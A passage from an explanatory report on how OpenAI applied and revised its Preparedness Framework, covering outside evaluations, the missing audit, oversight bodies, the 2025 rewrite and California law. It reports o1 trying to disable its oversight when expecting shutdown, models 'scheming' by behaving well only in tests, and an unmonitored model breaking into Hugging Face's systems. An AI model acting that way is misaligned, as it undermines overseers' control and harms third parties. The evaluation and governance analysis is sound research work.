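Two outside groups, METR and Apollo Research, assessed GPT-4o, but only after OpenAI had released its text version, so their findings could not influence that launch. METR gave the model 86 long tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and found no significant increase in ability over GPT-4. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, thought it unlikely that GPT-4o was capable of catastrophic "scheming", meaning gaming the mechanisms that humans use to oversee AI. Both findings supported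 OpenAI's ratings.

For o1, both groups' findings appeared in the card on launch day, but the groups had limited access to the model. METR worked with an earlier checkpoint and didn't know the format the model had learned for using tools. With some adjustments to the surrounding software, o1 performed about as well as humans given two hours per task. METR did not consider this a good upper limit on the model's abilities, because it estimated that about 70% of the observed failures were probably spurious, including cases where the model misused its tools.

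Mowshowitz suspected that similar problems had lowered the scores in OpenAI's own tests of autonomy and cybersecurity. He thought o1 might really be medium in those categories, but said he would be surprised if it were high.

Apollo could not see o1's private reasoning, so it relied on short summaries that it prompted the model to give. When Apollo told o1 to pursue a goal at all costs and led it to expect a shutdown, the model tried to disable its oversight in 5% of cases. Apollo considered a catastrophe unlikely because o1 did not seem capable enough of acting independently, though Apollo had not designed its tests to measure that ability.

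The US and UK AI Safety Institutes also tested o1 before its release. OpenAI mentioned the tests in its system card but left out the results. The institutes published them in a joint technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), which covers biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives an overview of the findings. The institutes said they tested "a version of" o1, so the released model may have performed differently.

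### The missing audit

None of this was the audit that OpenAI had promised. The beta framework listed "audits" and "external access" as separate commitments. External access meant letting researchers and governments test the models, which OpenAI did. An audit meant having outsiders check OpenAI's own results, but METR, Apollo and the institutes ran their own tests and reported what they found. Such tests can show that a model is bad at hacking without showing that OpenAI measured its hacking ability properly.

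No audit of this kind from the beta framework's 16 months has become public. OpenAI may have commissioned one privately, and the framework set no deadline. The framework's audit clause did not depend on the level of risk, although The Washington Post described outside auditors as necessary only if risks were high enough. An audit could have provided some assurance about OpenAI's practices. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the newspaper that the public had "no meaningful assurances" that companies were following their internal policies faithfully or using credible methods.

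METR's later work on gpt-oss-120b came closer, because METR reviewed OpenAI's methods and sent 17 recommendations to its researchers and the SAG. But the review took place after the beta framework had ended, and OpenAI let METR recommend only additional tests or better ways of bringing out dangerous abilities, and only if OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days.

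## Did the Safety Advisory Group and the board oversee decisions, and what changed in 2025?

OpenAI set up the oversight bodies described in the beta framework, and according to its own documents, they reviewed several launches. There is no clear public evidence that the Safety Advisory Group or the board delayed or reversed a launch while that framework applied. In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote the framework and removed two promises it had not visibly kept, one on testing fine-tuned models and one on independent audits. Its list of changes left out both removals.

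### The Preparedness team

Aleksander Mądry led the Preparedness team for about seven months after the framework came out. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning without announcing it publicly. According to Obsolete, the move came days before US senators wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about safety at the company. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, and Tejal Patwardhan managed the daily work.

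Candela gave up the role around late March 2025, again without a company announcement. He disclosed it on LinkedIn on April 14, writing that he had become an "intern" on a team building healthcare applications. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had recently reorganised its safety staff. The SAG now handled all governance, and several teams shared the preparedness work, each covering an area such as capabilities, evaluations or safeguards.

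The beta framework did not prohibit OpenAI from reorganising, so these changes did not breach it. They did make responsibility harder to trace, because the framework had assigned the tests and the scorecard to one team. GPT-4.1, the only main launch without published ratings, came about three weeks after Candela left the role. No public evidence connects the two events, and OpenAI gave a different reason for the missing system card.

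Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving in July 2026 as OpenAI merged safety with research under a new vice-president. The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team that month. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

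### The Safety Advisory Group

The system cards record some of the SAG's work. For GPT-4o, the group recommended the ratings that OpenAI published. For o1 and o3-mini, it chose to give safeguards no credit. These entries are good evidence that the group reviewed test results and reached conclusions. They record no dissent and no case in which leadership rejected the group's advice, so they cannot show how much influence the group had when people disagreed.

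By April 2025 the chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years. The spokesperson told Obsolete that she had led the group for two months and was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including decisions about which safeguards a model needed. OpenAI has given less detail about the other members. The 2025 framework does not name them, so outsiders cannot tell how many also had a stake in releasing products on time.

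### The board's committee

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 to advise the full board on critical safety and security decisions. GPT-4o had already launched, so the committee could not have overseen that release. Altman was one of the first members. Under the beta framework, the chief executive or someone he designated made the release decisions, so Altman sat on the committee that was supposed to oversee his own choices. Mądry and four other senior staff were also members.

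In September 2024 OpenAI announced that Altman had left the committee and that Zico Kolter, a board member and professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it. Altman's departure removed the most obvious conflict of interest. OpenAI later declined to tell Obsolete why he had left. Of the committee's five original staff members besides Altman, only Matt Knight, the head of security, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, still had the same or similar jobs by April 2025.

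There is some evidence that the SSC did its work. In its September 2024 announcement, OpenAI reported that the SSC and the full board had reviewed the safety assessment of the first o1 models. Its February 2025 progress report, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, stated that the SSC oversees major releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved, but gave no example of a delay.

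The lack of a known delay is weak evidence for or against effective oversight. Every rating OpenAI published was medium or low, so the framework's rules gave the board no reason to block a launch. A more demanding board could still have asked why there was no public audit, or why the company had not fine-tuned its newer models for the worst-case tests, but if OpenAI's board did ask, no answer has been made public.

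### What former employees could see

Several people who left OpenAI in this period criticised its approach to safety, but most were not talking about the Preparedness Framework. Jan Leike, who resigned in May 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". As co-lead of the Superalignment team, which researched how to control AI systems smarter than people, he was senior enough to judge the company's priorities. *Fortune* reported that his team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it, but that promise was separate from the framework, and he left in the same month as the first major launch under the framework.

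William Saunders, another former Superalignment researcher, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that OpenAI had pioneered some tests for dangerous capabilities but had repeatedly put speed ahead of rigour. He had resigned that February, before GPT-4o was released, so he did not see that launch or later ones from the inside.

Miles Brundage stayed until October 2024 and advised the company on its readiness for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most work. When he left, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for it. OpenAI could still have kept every promise in the framework, since a company can follow an inadequate plan. Brundage also said he left partly because of limits on what he could publish.

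The anonymous accounts are more directly relevant but harder to check. The most damaging is the *Washington Post*'s account of the rushed GPT-4o tests, because it concerns this framework and a particular launch. A former senior employee told Obsolete that at one point Mądry was the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Another former employee wrote that they could never tell what OpenAI had promised or whether it had followed through, because safety procedures were so "siloed". If that was typical, many insiders could not tell whether OpenAI was keeping its commitments, so their silence is little evidence that it was.

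None of these accounts describes leadership overruling the SAG or the board refusing to act on a warning. They are better evidence that safety staff had limited influence than that OpenAI broke any specific commitment.

### The April 2025 rewrite

The February progress report had said to expect a new version of the framework that year. The beta framework required a reasoned case for any change, which then went through the SAG and leadership like other decisions, but it did not require OpenAI to publish that case. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on April 15, explains many of the changes and ends with a log of the "key" ones.

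| Subject | Beta framework | 2025 framework | Listed in the change log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case tests | Includes versions fine-tuned for a particular misuse | Uses a version that rarely refuses, with the best available software; fine-tuning is an example for models whose weights OpenAI will release | Only as "more detail" on testing |
| Outside checks | Third parties "will" audit the results | Outside testing where OpenAI thinks a launch warrants it and it is feasible | No |
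| Retesting | At every twofold rise in effective compute | Before each launch the framework covers, and sometimes during development | No |
| Persuasion | One of four rated categories | Outside the framework | Yes |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High and critical | Yes |
| Safety drills | At least yearly, as a recommendation | A lower priority | Yes |
| Rivals' releases | No clause | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, under conditions | Yes |
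| Misalignment during internal use | One sentence on misalignment, about critical risk | Safeguards for large-scale internal use of models rated high for cybersecurity | Only as part of new safeguard guidelines |

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who had checked the fine-tuning promise, objected on the day of publication that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, also quoted him as "overall happy" that the company had updated the document, which he thought had probably taken a lot of work. His charge holds up, because OpenAI wrote in the change log that it had clarified how it brings out a model's abilities but did not mention there that it had given up a promise.

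There is a reasonable argument for the new rule on fine-tuning. OpenAI wants its tests to approximate what a likely attacker could get out of a model, and customers who use a model only through its service cannot retrain it freely. If OpenAI releases the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can retrain it. The argument is weaker if the weights might be stolen, because the thief could fine-tune them too.

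Stein-Perlman considered the rewrite clearer and better but still inadequate. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he called the new audit language "weaker but more honest", because OpenAI had ignored the old commitment. That seems the fairest reading of both removals, which changed little about what OpenAI visibly did but took away the standard outsiders could use to fault it.

### OpenAI's reasons, and the replies

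OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) argued that the company needed automated tests to keep up with reasoning models, which can improve often, sometimes without a major new training run. Slower "deep dives", which may include expert red teaming or laboratory studies, would check that the automated tests measured the right things. Improvement without major training runs explains why a trigger based on computing power had become less useful, but not why OpenAI dropped audits, which could also have checked the automated tests.

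OpenAI removed the low and medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. This is true in that neither level ever stopped a launch, but the public learned from the move from low to medium that o1 could help experts plan a known biological threat. Under the new system, a model can become considerably more dangerous before it crosses a threshold.

*Fortune* presented another change as a loosening, since OpenAI would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable precautions. But the old limit applied to the risk after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a model that was high risk without them. The 2025 framework changed the evidence OpenAI uses to judge safeguards. Under the beta framework, OpenAI planned to repeat its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, a method it now called "flawed". Stein-Perlman agreed, because a safeguard may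 block a plain question and still fail against a jailbreak. The 2025 framework instead calls for an assessment of each safeguard, but requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. He objected that this phrase could describe the right standard for any danger and doesn't specify how sure OpenAI has to be.

OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion drew the most public criticism. The company now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and it concluded that persuasion did not qualify. It planned to rely instead on usage rules, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Oren Etzioni, who founded a nonprofit that fights manipulated media, told Goldman and Kahn that this was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. An unnamed safety researcher with no tie to OpenAI defended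 the decision, saying that persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon. Stein-Perlman also thought the removal was right, though he worried about manipulation by AI systems themselves.

The clause on rivals lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the adjustment publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Stein-Perlman liked the clause but did not trust OpenAI to remain the more careful company. Outsiders can check the requirement to announce an adjustment, which they could not do with many of the beta framework's promises.

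The 2025 framework improved on the beta version's treatment of misalignment, meaning an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The beta framework's deployment rule did not cover use inside OpenAI. The 2025 framework covers some internal use, including that of powerful agents that OpenAI never sells. Stein-Perlman worried most about OpenAI's suggestion that good behaviour in tests could show that a model was safe, because a scheming model could behave well in tests and cause harm only rarely afterwards.

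The internal hierarchy barely changed in 2025. Leadership still appoints the SAG and can decide without it, and the board can still reverse a decision. Under the beta framework, the board received case documents at the same time as leadership. Now the board's SSC receives "visibility into processes" and can demand reports. Employees gained the right to request a summary of test results and of the SAG's recommendation, with exceptions for sensitive material. That would have helped the former employee who could not tell what OpenAI had promised. Stein-Perlman expected leadership to get its way regardless, a prediction about people's behavior that can't be checked against the framework's text.

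### From promise to legal duty

Before 2026, breaking the framework could damage OpenAI's reputation, but no law specifically penalized it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken this law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

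Altman had described the model as the first to reach a "high" rating for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this rating triggered safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI did not appear to have put in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and that this model did not have it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

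The text partly supports each side. Its list of required safeguards includes protection against misalignment during large-scale internal use, with no condition about autonomy. The phrase OpenAI relies on, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", appears next to that list, in the description of the risk. Stein-Perlman wrote in April 2025 that the text was unclear and that the safeguards might apply only to autonomous models, so OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity to defend this launch. But OpenAI had ten months to fix the wording, and it clarified its intention only in the safety report for the model in dispute.

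OpenAI also had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and expert judgement, including the SAG's. A group appointed by OpenAI's leadership therefore helped decide whether a legal obligation applied to the company. The California attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators. It is now the company's official framework under the California law and summarises its framework under the European Union's code of practice for AI. The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's own policy for the most serious risks. Having two documents may make it harder to treat a breach of the Preparedness Framework alone as a breach of California law, although the law also forbids misleading statements about compliance.

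The newer document restores "harmful manipulation", including election interference, as a risk category. This only partly reverses the 2025 removal, because OpenAI calls its approach to the category exploratory and sets no tiers for it. Under a stricter rule on amendments, OpenAI must present material updates to the SSC, now a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and publish the changes and its justification within 30 days. A similar rule in 2025 would have made it much harder for OpenAI to drop the audit promise without comment.

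### The version now in force

In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a critical cybersecurity rating for Astra, a model still in development. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and let some other work continue. Whether this satisfied the rule depends on whether the new controls count as the safeguards standard that OpenAI had yet to specify for critical models.

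Separately, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pachocki said OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated the model's abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The 2025 framework had begun to address such dangers from internal use.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and was keeping the largest planned run on hold. In it, OpenAI also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework. Neither August announcement mentions the SAG or the board, so the public cannot tell what part they played in the most significant slowdown OpenAI has disclosed under the framework.

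In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the critical level. On September 1, 2026, its *Path to Astra* rated Astra as critical but still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement since.
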